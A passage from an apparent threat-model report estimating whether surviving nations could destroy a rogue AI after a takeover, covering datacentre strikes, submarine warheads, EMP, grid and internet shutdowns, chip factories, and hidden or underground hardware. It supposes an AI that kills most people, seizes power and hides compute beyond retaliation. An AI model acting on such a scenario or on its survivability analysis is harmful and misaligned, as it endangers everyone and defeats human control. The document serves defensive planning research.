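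On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, "objects" hit a datacentre in one of Amazon's three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, citing Amazon's status page, reported that the fire department cut the power, including the generators. About a day and a half later, Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had come down close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an outage tracker's copy of Amazon's posts, lists structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting.

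Two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired. The third kept running, but the extra traffic strained it, according to Halverson in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure*. Customers in both countries had trouble with rented servers, file storage, databases, monitoring tools and the website they use to manage them. Banking apps and payment platforms in the region also went down, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

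Amazon's first estimates of the repair time were much too short. On 2 March it expected recovery in Bahrain to take "many hours", and a few hours later "at least a day". By 3 March it was warning of a prolonged recovery, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. A second Bahrain site was damaged in April, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). More than six months after the first strikes, The Wall Street Journal counted over 130 services still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, with five restored in each.

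In mid-September Amazon announced that it could not restore anything customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). In Bahrain it had run out of ways to recover data that customers hadn't copied elsewhere before the region went offline, and it promised its next update for early 2027.

Status pages are a poor guide to when the services came back. Pingoru marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days, although most services there were still down in September. MongoDB, a database company that runs on Amazon's cloud, also labels its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) page "resolved", while noting that the problem is continuing.

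Amazon advised customers to switch to regions in the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific, and said in September that most had started up again elsewhere, from backups or from data that was still accessible. In an undated statement on the Bahrain region, Amazon also said that a large number of customers were already running from other parts of the world. The UAE, which normally keeps domestic companies' data in the country, allowed some organisations to send theirs abroad. MongoDB's customers in Bahrain, however, could neither move their databases nor restore them from backups there.

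There is much less evidence that an Oracle datacentre was damaged, although some accounts include one. ABP Live's *Did Iran Target Oracle's Dubai Data Center?* (2026) reports that on 2 April Iranian media claimed a strike on an Oracle facility in Dubai, and that the city's media office called this fake news. Two days later, debris from an intercepted missile or drone fell on the front of an Oracle building in a Dubai business district. ANI's *UAE: Debris from aerial interception hits building in Dubai Internet City* quotes officials who called it a minor incident with no injuries. Neither report identifies the building as a datacentre.

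The Amazon case supports a fairly high value of *p* for weapons that arrive. Drones put large commercial buildings out of use for more than half a year, and in Bahrain even a near miss did serious damage. The case doesn't show how many weapons would arrive. Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, but most had other targets, and nobody outside Iran knows how many were meant for datacentres.

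The independence assumption also failed for the defender in this case. Zones protect customers well if fires and power cuts strike one zone at a time. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that losing two of three zones at once broke the standard recovery plans. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and exceeded what its services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

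The Amazon case is weak evidence about AI capacity. Amazon hasn't disclosed how many accelerators the buildings contained, or how many of their servers still work. These were general cloud facilities, and The Wall Street Journal notes that AI datacentres tend to be far larger. Amazon also has dozens of other regions, so it has little reason to salvage chips from a burnt building in a war zone, whereas an AI that had lost most of its hardware would have a strong reason to try, if it had robots or people to do the work.

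Customers could move because the rest of Amazon's network was intact and had room for them. After a worldwide attack, an AI would still have its stored weights, but the work of the destroyed sites would have to compete for the remaining hardware.

Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE is reconsidering its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI complex. One option, according to EnterpriseAM, is a network of datacentres across the country. An attacker would then have to hit more aim points to destroy the same amount of hardware.

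### The forces that might be left

A surprise attack with pathogens would leave missiles intact in their silos but could kill the people able to launch them. Submarine crews already at sea would be the most likely to escape infection, so the warheads on their submarines are a sensible minimum for the surviving force. The actual number could be lower, because the drones in *AI 2027* also hunt down submarine crews.

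None of the five main nuclear powers publishes how many warheads it has at sea at any given time. The ranges below are rough and combine common public estimates from the mid-2020s of how many submarines are usually at sea and how many warheads each one carries. The number of aim points is based on two warheads per aim point, which gives a 96 percent chance that at least one works if each warhead works 80 percent of the time.

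| Country | Submarines at sea | Warheads at sea | Aim points at two warheads each | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8–10 | 650–900 | 325–450 | Hundreds |
| Russia | 1–2 | 60–200 | 30–100 | Tens |
| France | 1 | 80–100 | 40–50 | Tens |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 40–50 | 20–25 | Tens |
| China | 1–2 | 12–25 | 6–12 | About ten |
| Together | 12–16 | 840–1,275 | 420–640 | Hundreds |

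The American figure could rise because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The United States could put more warheads on each missile than it did under the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Targeting Project* (2026) criticizes the analysis behind the size of the American arsenal as largely subjective, abstract or secret, so outsiders can't easily check how many warheads planners think they need per target.

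*The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, a public proposal from the nuclear disarmament group Global Zero, gives a similar ratio. It argues that the United States could deter attacks with 445 aim points and fewer than 700 warheads on five submarines, or at most 1.6 warheads per aim point. It assumes that conventional and cyber forces would do part of the job. At 1.6 warheads per aim point, the American warheads at sea would cover roughly 400 to 570 aim points.

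If each of the 99 listed sites needs one nuclear aim point, American submarines could cover the list about three to five times. Russian submarines might just be able to cover it once, but French, British or Chinese submarines could not. Destroying 80 percent of the world's hardware would mean hitting 350 to 1,300 sites, and even all five fleets together might not have enough warheads for that. No country's submarines could destroy the thousands of small places that may hold a working copy of the model.

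These estimates favor the attackers, because they treat every warhead as a separate weapon that can go anywhere. A submarine's missile usually carries several warheads, which must land in the same general region, so attacking an isolated site may use up most of a missile. The five countries would also have to divide the targets among themselves; otherwise, several countries might fire at the same famous campuses.

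The crews would also need a target list. The 1961 briefing warned that there was no quick way to rework the plan after the order to carry it out. Even in the 1990s, preparing a new version traditionally took 14 to 18 months, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council, although by then the military also had procedures for unplanned situations. A list of datacentres prepared in advance would be very useful to the surviving commanders, but judging by Epoch AI's figures, it would quickly go out of date.

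Land-based missiles and bombers might survive too. The United States has about 400 missiles in silos, most with a single warhead, and their launch crews work underground. If half of these missiles remained usable, they could cover another 100 aim points with two warheads each. That would help with the larger sites but would still fall far short of covering thousands of aim points.

Conventional weapons are more plentiful but have shorter ranges and damage smaller areas. Typical long-range cruise missiles fly about 1,000 to 2,500 km. Amazon's Gulf datacentres were within about 320 km of Iran, but most of the world's AI hardware is in the United States, far from other countries' launchers. Foreign ships or aircraft would have to come fairly close to American shores to reach it, and sites deep inland might still be out of range. American forces wouldn't have this problem on their own territory,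 where surviving aircraft could drop ordinary bombs.

A campus that one nuclear weapon could destroy may take dozens of conventional ones. If each of the 99 listed sites had ten buildings, and each building needed four missiles, destroying them all would take about 4,000 missiles. The United States and perhaps Russia or China might have that many cruise missiles of all types in peacetime, but a surprise attack would leave fewer people to load and fire them. For most countries, the surviving conventional forces would be enough to hit tens of building-sized aim points within range. U.S. forces might be able to hit hundreds, if enough air bases and crews survived. Hitting thousands of aim points would take a long campaign with repeated flights, and the AI would have time between strikes to repair what it could and move its work.

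## Attacking power, networks and chip factories instead

Submarine-based missiles could cover a few hundred aim points, while thousands of places may be able to run a copy of the model. All of those places need electricity, most use the internet, and nearly all of their chips came from the same few factories. An attacker might therefore need far fewer targets if it hit the things the hardware depends on. But most of these attacks leave the hardware intact, so it matters how long their effects last.

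### Electricity

A large datacentre normally takes its power from the high-voltage grid. Batteries cover the first minutes of an outage, and then diesel generators take over if the owner has installed enough of them. Running a giant site this way for long is hard because of the fuel. A site that draws one gigawatt uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, and a big diesel generator gets about 4 kilowatt-hours out of a litre:

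24 million ÷ 4 = 6 million litres a day.

That is 200 road tankers a day, each carrying 30,000 litres, or one every seven minutes. A gas-fired plant would burn around 5 million cubic metres of gas a day, roughly what a million American homes use, and in practice would need a pipeline to supply it.

A single node needs about 13 kilowatts with cooling. A small generator is less efficient than a large one, producing perhaps 3 kilowatt-hours per litre of fuel, but it could run the node on about 100 litres a day. A tanker load that lasts a gigawatt site seven minutes would run the node for ten months. A long blackout would therefore stop the largest sites first and might never stop some of the smallest.

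Batteries do little to change this. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries* cites a forecast of 9.8 gigawatt-hours of storage to accompany gas generators at datacentres through 2030. If that is their total capacity, all of these batteries together could run a one-gigawatt site for about ten hours. Developers install them partly because the power demand of a training run fluctuates faster than gas generators can follow.

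On-site power stations matter more. *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* (Marshall, 2026) reports that developers intend to supply their own power for 30 percent of planned datacentre capacity, mostly with natural gas, according to the research firm Cleanview. The firm found developers buying cruise ship engines and ordering generators from a supersonic aircraft company because ordinary turbines were sold out. By June 2026 it had counted 59 off-grid power projects for American datacentres, more than 90 percent of them announced since the start of 2025 (Troutman, 2026). One is a 1.2-gigawatt plant for SpaceXAI's Colossus facility. Some of this independence from the grid may be temporary, since an industry source quoted by S&P Global regards on-site generation as a stopgap until a grid connection is ready.

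If on-site gas plants could run 30 percent of the world's AI hardware without the grid, even a complete grid collapse would leave the AI above the one-fifth threshold in the invented world. These plants would shut down if the gas pipelines stopped. They also stand next to the computers they supply, so an attacker who hits the site directly may not need a separate aim point for them.

Attacking the grid shortens the list of targets only if a few strikes can black out a whole region, because cutting the supply to each site separately takes about as many strikes as destroying the sites. The AI also needs only a small part of a region's power. The 39 million H100e running in late November would draw something like 50 gigawatts with cooling, while the world generates about 3,500 gigawatts on average. AI hardware uses about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and perhaps 7 percent in the United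 States. An AI in control of the grid could send the remaining power to its own sites, and after killing most people it would have few competing customers. The attacker could cut off the datacentres without destroying 93 percent of American generation, because surviving power stations are no use to a datacentre without working lines between them. But a partial blackout that would be a disaster for a country of 340 million people might barely affect the computers.

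A blackout can disable the AI while it lasts, but nearly all the chips and all the stored weights survive, so the AI can restart once people or robots restore the power. Repairs could take anywhere from hours to more than a year, depending on what broke. If the AI attacked before it could run power stations without people, the grid might fail within days even without retaliation.

### Electromagnetic pulse

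A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that wires pick up as aerials do. The pulse doesn't directly harm people on the ground. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific disrupted radio stations and electronic equipment in Hawaii, about 1,300 km away, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* (2008). The first part of the pulse lasts up to a millionth of a second and can damage electronics, the second resembles lightning, and the last is slower and mainly affects very long conductors such as power lines.

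In a November 2025 RAND study, Vermeer examined whether the United States could use such pulses against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He limited himself to methods that one country could use alone, quickly and with global reach. After a first look, he left out missile strikes on datacentres or power plants because he thought they would be hard to scale up worldwide.

Vermeer concentrates on the first, fast part of the pulse. At its strongest it reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, which puts 500 volts on a wire one centimetre long and could permanently damage a small component. Devices attached to long cables are in greater danger because longer wires collect more energy. Metal walls without windows weaken the field tenfold, leaving 50 volts on the same one-centimetre wire. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but still a useful amount. Many devices also have built-in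 protection against static electricity. He thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded simply because of how they are built.

Vermeer thinks using EMP against an AI would make sense only if four assumptions held. The pulse would have to do enough damage to real equipment in real buildings, and he sees no practical way to test this without setting one off. There would have to be enough suitable weapons. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity's ability to keep fighting. And other nuclear powers would have to decide not to fire back, even though the launch would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. He considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, particularly for an attack on the whole world. Where the targets are known, he would rather cut the power to a group of datacentres or a region.

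The number of weapons is the least of these problems. One explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150:

15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150.

The detonations would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. American submarines alone probably have 650 to 900 warheads at sea, so 150 detonations are feasible if the missiles and warheads are suitable.

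EMP has no advantage against the large sites. Destroying the 99 listed sites takes 99 aim points, or about 200 warheads at two each, and the result is much less uncertain. EMP is more promising against the small installations, because the attacker doesn't need to know where they are. If 70 percent of the 8,750 small installations in the middle estimate were in the United States, there would be about 6,100 there. At the 1961 ratio for merging targets, destroying them would take about 1,750 aim points, while an EMP attack would take 50 to 100 high-altitude explosions. But if even one in ten of those installations still had a working server, the AI would have about 600 left and the attack would have failed to eliminate it.

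The main objection to attacking the grid or electronics in general is the harm to people. Water, food, fuel and emergency services all depend on electricity, and the commission Congress set up in 2001 to study EMP warned that many people might die if much of the American grid stayed down for long.

### What the tests found

The EMP Commission's 2008 report, *Critical National Infrastructures*, describes simulator tests on a selection of the small computers that control power stations, pipelines and factories. Every system failed in some way. On a single device, one port might work badly, another might be physically damaged and a third might be fine. The commission calculated that a 200-foot network cable would pick up about seven times as much current as the 25-foot cable in the tests, which fits Vermeer's argument about cable length. The simulator didn't reproduce every feature of a real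 pulse, so the commission had to use judgment to apply the results outside the tests.

The commission also tested servers, routers and network switches for telephone companies. Some equipment only restarted, but some was permanently damaged and needed new parts, such as network cards. The commission assumed that the newest equipment in the core of the network, connected by optical fibre, would mostly survive, but it wanted more tests to confirm this.

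Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a modern AI server in a realistic building, so conclusions about AI hardware are indirect. The servers have some protection because fibre doesn't pick up the pulse and the copper cables inside a rack are only a metre or two long. Power cables are much longer, and in *Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP*, Rooney, Bollen and colleagues (2020) expect large voltages and currents in exposed electrical lines. A site might therefore stop running because its power or cooling controls had failed, even if most of its chips survived. Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers* reports that many operators have left EMP out of their risk assessments and done nothing to protect against it.

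Experts disagree most about the grid. The Electric Power Research Institute, or EPRI (2019), studied it for three years, partly by testing protective relays, the devices that disconnect a power line before a fault can damage equipment. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* reports that a moderately strong pulse could disrupt or damage about 5 percent of the relays on transmission lines in a large grid, and a more severe one about 15 percent. EPRI thought a blackout across several states was possible but found no support for the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting years. The study covered only the transmission system, not power stations or local distribution.

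Members of the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group organised by the US Air Force's Air University, criticised EPRI's study in OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to Americas Electric Grid* (2019). The EMP Commission had found that relays malfunctioned at 3,000 to 5,000 volts, while EPRI's failed only at 15,000 to 80,000. EPRI didn't disclose which models it had tested, so outsiders can't tell whether it picked tougher ones. The task force also objected that EPRI assumed a single weapon and modelled the slow part of the pulse at less than half the strength of the commission's figure, which comes from Soviet tests over Kazakhstan.

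Its best argument is that relay failures could cascade, since a five percent failure rate means thousands of failures at the same moment. In 2003, trees touching power lines set off a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the same part of the country where EPRI predicted limited regional failures. The critics also point out that electricity companies fund EPRI, which is a reason to check its work, but the disagreements over relay voltages and cascading failures would matter whoever had paid for it.

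The Congressional Research Service found a similar split over ordinary electronics. Some analysts say that modern commercial equipment has proved surprisingly resistant in limited testing. Others think some of those tests were flawed, and that circuits become more vulnerable as they get smaller. Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio (2019), who led the task force, write in *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2.0* that there is consensus that such an event is technically feasible, but little consensus about how much damage it would do.

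The effect could therefore last minutes if equipment only needs to restart, or more than a year if large parts of the grid need replacing. The EMP Commission expected telephone sites to have 4 to 72 hours of backup power, after which they would need fuel deliveries. EMP might incapacitate an AI if the pessimists are right about the grid and the AI can't repair it. The stored weights and a good part of the chips would very likely survive, but attackers couldn't know beforehand how many chips would.

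### Cutting the internet

An internet shutdown would cut an AI's copies off from the outside world but wouldn't stop them, because each copy runs independently. They couldn't receive new information or instructions, and they couldn't control a distant factory or army without some other link. Copies at different sites would have to act on earlier plans or on guesses about what the others were doing.

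How much this hampers the AI depends on the remaining bandwidth. Exchanging full gradients between two training sites took 1.6 terabits a second in the earlier example, and few backup links could carry that. Text needs very little bandwidth, since a stream that produces 20 tokens a second sends only about 640 bits a second. A one-megabit satellite link could carry about 1,500 such streams. A shutdown that removed 99.9 percent of the world's bandwidth would end most training across several sites but leave plenty of bandwidth for copies to exchange messages.

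Vermeer examines three ways to shut the internet down. The first targets the routing system, which networks use to share information about where to send traffic. If all the biggest backbone companies withdrew their routes at the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, no official list of them exists, and automatic monitoring would probably undo or filter out many of the changes. An AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

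The second targets the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that operate its 13 root servers are based in the United States and the rest in allied countries, so Vermeer thinks this might be the more manageable option. Other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers went down. An AI also needs the names much less than humans do, since a program can store the numbers.

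The third is to disconnect the physical network. More than 1,000 exchanges connect networks to one another, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. He doubts anyone could cut everything, because large companies have private cables and satellites would still work. Disconnecting the network by hand would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

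All three would slow the AI's spread or contain it, but destroying it would take some other method. The people doing that, including any surviving missile forces, would have lost the internet too. A shutdown would leave all the hardware and every copy of the AI in place, though it might help incapacitate the AI for as long as people could keep the shutdown going, mainly by cutting the datacentres off from the machines they control.

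Vermeer also discusses software weapons, which wouldn't need a target list. One kind, "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power that the rogue AI could otherwise use. The other, a hunter-killer AI, would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He considers these options more promising than EMP or a shutdown, but highly speculative. The restrictions needed to keep a hunter-killer under human control might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI, but without them it could become a second rogue AI.

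In Vermeer's analysis, its main advantage is that people could give it whole datacentres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. After a successful takeover, the rogue AI would have the datacentres and its opponent would have to scavenge. These weapons also need a working network, so Vermeer suggests using them first and then shutting down the internet to contain whatever is left. He concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, that governments should coordinate their plans before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most.

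### Chip factories

The processors, fast memory and packaging for AI accelerators probably depend on a few dozen plants, even counting those of Huawei's Chinese suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the processors for nearly all leading accelerators outside China, including those of Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Most of its advanced plants are in Taiwan, with some production in Arizona. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the fast memory. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. A single French or British submarine at sea might have enough warheads for most of these plants.

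Destroying the factories would stop production of new chips but would not affect those already in use. The AI would still have its 39 million H100e and might gain more for a few months, because by the earlier estimates about 10 million H100e had left the factories by the end of November but were not yet running. On the trend before the attack, world capacity would have reached about 100 million H100e a year later. Without the factories, it would stop at 49 million or less and then shrink as chips failed.

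How fast the stock of working chips would shrink is uncertain. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta traced around 200 interruptions to faulty chips or their memory, according to its technical report. That corresponds to about 8 percent of the chips per year, although some of them may have worked again after a reset. If a constant fraction *f* fails each year and nobody can make replacements, (1 − *f*)^*t* of the chips still work after *t* years.

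| Chips that fail each year | Left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time until a fifth is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 74% | 53 years |
| 8% | 92% | 66% | 43% | 19 years |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 7 years |

The lifetime of five to seven years in the AI Impacts post corresponds to about 15 percent a year, which is between the last two rows. That may be too pessimistic for an owner who can't get new chips. Companies often replace chips because newer ones do more work per watt, and in 2023 cloud providers were still renting out Nvidia's K80, a chip from 2014. The top row is probably too optimistic for later years, because failures become more common as parts wear out. Fans, pumps, power supplies and drives also fail. Many more factories make these parts than make chips, and broken servers can supply spares, but the owner would still need people to do the repairs.

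Attacking the factories therefore can't eliminate the AI or quickly incapacitate it. It meets half of the no-recovery standard, because the AI can't replace lost hardware but can still train successors on what it has left. Attacking the factories does more when combined with strikes on the largest sites, because it makes the losses at those sites permanent. If an attack on the 99 listed sites left 22 million H100e, and 8 percent of the remaining hardware failed each year, the AI would have about 14.5 million after five years. With the factories intact, it could have made up the loss in less than a year at the 2026 rate of production, assuming it could keep production going after the attack.

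A new leading-edge factory usually takes three or four years to build and start up, and it would take much longer without the suppliers and engineers that the AI Impacts post discusses. But the AI doesn't need the best chips. Huawei's accelerators come from factories without the most advanced printing machines, and its Horinger site still gets about 40 percent as much computing from a megawatt as Colossus 2. Hundreds of plants make older kinds of chips, and an attacker would have to target at least some of them to rule out worse but usable accelerators. Even in the table's fastest case, the AI would take seven years to lose four-fifths of its hardware, so the surviving states would have to keep finding and destroying replacement factories for that long.

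## Hidden, hardened and newly built hardware

The target counts so far assume that the surviving states know where the hardware is and that nobody has prepared for the strike. Epoch AI's public list, the best available, covers a little over 40 percent of the world's AI hardware. Much of the rest is in ordinary-looking buildings or went into service after the list's last update. An AI that planned its attack might also have kept some hardware where missiles were unlikely to reach it.

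### What gives a site away

A campus that draws a gigawatt is almost impossible to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features that together distinguish an AI datacentre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation. For the Abilene campus, six sources put the power of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts.

The search for a datacentre often begins with a hint from another source. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had datacentres in a certain American county, then looked through images of the area and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in another state. A building that has never been in the news and doesn't resemble any known datacentre is much harder to find.

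Big sites also need big power lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that public satellite images already show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of electricity. It suggests sending inspectors to every smelter in case someone has secretly turned one into a datacentre. Inspections could work in peacetime, but a submarine commander couldn't send inspectors after an attack.

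Satellite images reveal less about smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that analysts probably can't tell an AI datacentre from an ordinary one in these images, and may mistake either for another kind of industrial building. Infrared images help somewhat, because a working datacentre stays at nearly the same temperature all day, but heat only shows that a building uses a lot of power. SatVu, which sells such images, claims they can show whether all or only part of a facility is running, according to DataCentreNews UK.

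The table gives rough orders of magnitude, at 1,000 H100e per megawatt for everything larger than a node.

| IT power | H100e | Similar electricity use | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1 million | A mid-sized city | Images, power lines, permits, news |
| 100 MW | 100,000 | An electric steelworks | Usually the same, though researchers miss some |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | A factory or large hospital | Electricity bills and sales records, sometimes permits |
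| 1 MW | 1,000 | A big office building | Sales records, perhaps electricity bills |
| 10 kW (one node) | 8 | A home car charger | Sales records, if anyone kept them |

AI sites get harder to identify in images as they get smaller, with no sharp cutoff. Epoch AI lists some sites under 50 megawatts but thinks it has missed many below 100. Design matters too, since a standard Amazon datacentre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Images probably lose most of their value somewhere between 100 and 10 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt AI site probably looks like any other commercial building. Ten megawatts is about 10,000 H100e, roughly the least hardware that can train a new large model in a few months. States that want to prevent recovery would therefore need to find sites that are barely identifiable in images.

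Sales records can help find hardware at a site of any size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that datacentres need many other specialised components, whose suppliers also keep records. But these records identify only the buyer, who may run the chips anywhere or resell them. Someone would also have to collect the records and match them to buildings before the attack, while the companies that hold them still exist.

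### Chips with no known location

About 22 million H100e are missing from the public list, but their owners and electricity suppliers know where they are. Governments with access to those companies could locate most of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China to control AI chips. It estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in giant datacentres and customer records lead to the rest.

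The remaining 1.5 percent of 39 million H100e is 585,000, more than a third of the capacity of Colossus 2. That estimate also assumes that two rival governments cooperate and have time to audit companies. A state working alone and in secret would presumably do worse.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips people can hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100e into China through 2025. Indictments and press investigations, taken at face value, account for nearly 300,000 of these, though courts haven't tested most of the allegations. To estimate the total from known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what fraction of diverted chips had been detected. It used a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

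One of the largest alleged gaps involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found servers at the company's sites with the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 chips would be around 111,000 H100e, more than Huawei's site at Horinger has. Nobody has publicly established where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

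Smuggled chips are hidden mainly from American investigators. Selling them is legal within China, and journalists found dozens of dealers advertising them there. Chinese authorities could probably locate many of the buyers if they wanted to. A Chinese target list may therefore include hardware that an American one lacks, but this could help the surviving states only if they shared their lists.

### Rules that would make chips report their location

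Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that US congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

The draft law does not specify how this would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips as possible methods. The semiconductor industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, told him privately that the company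 could do the tracking.

Nvidia has since announced that it will require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a little over 1 percent of the Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. World Journal's Chinese-language report *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the tool is a program on the customer's servers and that the chip has no built-in locator.

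These measures are meant to stop smuggling and would be of limited use for retaliation. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version of the bill that covers only chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. About 70 percent of the world's AI hardware is in the United States, where the rule wouldn't apply. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that it allows only "periodic" audits, while nuclear inspectors rely on short notice.

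Location reports may also be false. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says current chips are probably not secure enough to rule out tampering. Live reports would be of little use once a hostile AI controlled the servers that sent them, so the retaliating states would want an offline copy of reports from before the attack.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has proposed a much stricter treaty. It would require registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, to make secret training on scattered machines more expensive. A single H200 node, with 1,128 gigabytes and about 8 H100e, falls below both limits but can run DeepSeek V4 Pro.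 Even if every country obeyed the treaty, the register would omit thousands of places that could run a copy.

### How fast a target list goes out of date

The world's AI computing capacity grows about 2.6-fold a year. If all the growth happens at new places, a list that was complete *t* years ago covers

1 ÷ 2.6^*t*

of today's hardware. That is too pessimistic, since some new chips go into sites already on the list. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, for instance, grew from about 470,000 to 818,000 H100e in eleven months. The last column assumes that half of all growth happens at listed sites.

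| Age of the list | Covered if all growth is at new places | Covered if half is at listed sites |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 89% |
| 6 months | 62% | 81% |
| 1 year | 38% | 69% |
| 2 years | 15% | 57% |

Even if every weapon worked, a target list that was complete when drawn up would be too outdated to meet the invented world's one-fifth threshold for incapacitation after about three months in the middle column, or six and a half in the last. If a datacentre list took 14 to 18 months to revise, as the nuclear war plan once did, it would cover only 24 to 33 percent of the hardware in the worse of these two cases.

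Planners can avoid much of this problem for the largest sites. Epoch AI found that builders took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt after starting construction, and free satellite images show them clearing the land. Planners can therefore list a campus before it contains any chips. Smaller installations give less warning, especially when a company puts accelerators in a spare hall of an existing building.

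Operators rarely move a datacentre, so states using an out-of-date target list would miss new sites but seldom waste weapons on empty buildings. If the AI still depends on human industry when it attacks, construction largely stops and the list gets no worse. In *AI 2027*, however, the AI spends the three months before its attack covering open land with its own factories. Nobody would file permits for those, so states would need working satellites and people to study the images right up to the attack.

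### Hardware under rock

Underground datacentres exist, but the known ones are small by the standards of frontier AI. Pionen, a former civil defence bunker in Stockholm, has around a megawatt of power capacity. A former NATO ammunition store in Norway houses a datacentre of roughly 25 megawatts. The Lefdal datacentre, in an old Norwegian mine, has long advertised room for about 200 megawatts. It holds Norway's national supercomputer, Olivia, which has 304 accelerators. In China, Tencent has built a datacentre in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou, with space for a planned 300,000 servers. If these are ordinary servers that draw 300 watts each, they would use 90 megawatts.

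At full size, the Norwegian mine could hold about 200,000 H100e, half a percent of the world's AI hardware. That hardware could run thousands of copies of a frontier model and train a new one. If the mine kept its power and cooling, it could therefore be enough on its own to defeat an attempt at elimination, and possibly an attempt at no recovery. None of the underground sites mentioned here is known to contain anything near that much AI hardware today.

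Heat is the main limit on their size. Rock conducts it so slowly that a datacentre can't simply warm the surrounding hill. For a round cavern with a radius of 50 metres, walls 20 degrees warmer than the distant rock, and a typical conductivity of 3 watts per metre per degree, the steady flow of heat into the rock is

4π × 3 × 50 × 20 ≈ 38,000 watts.

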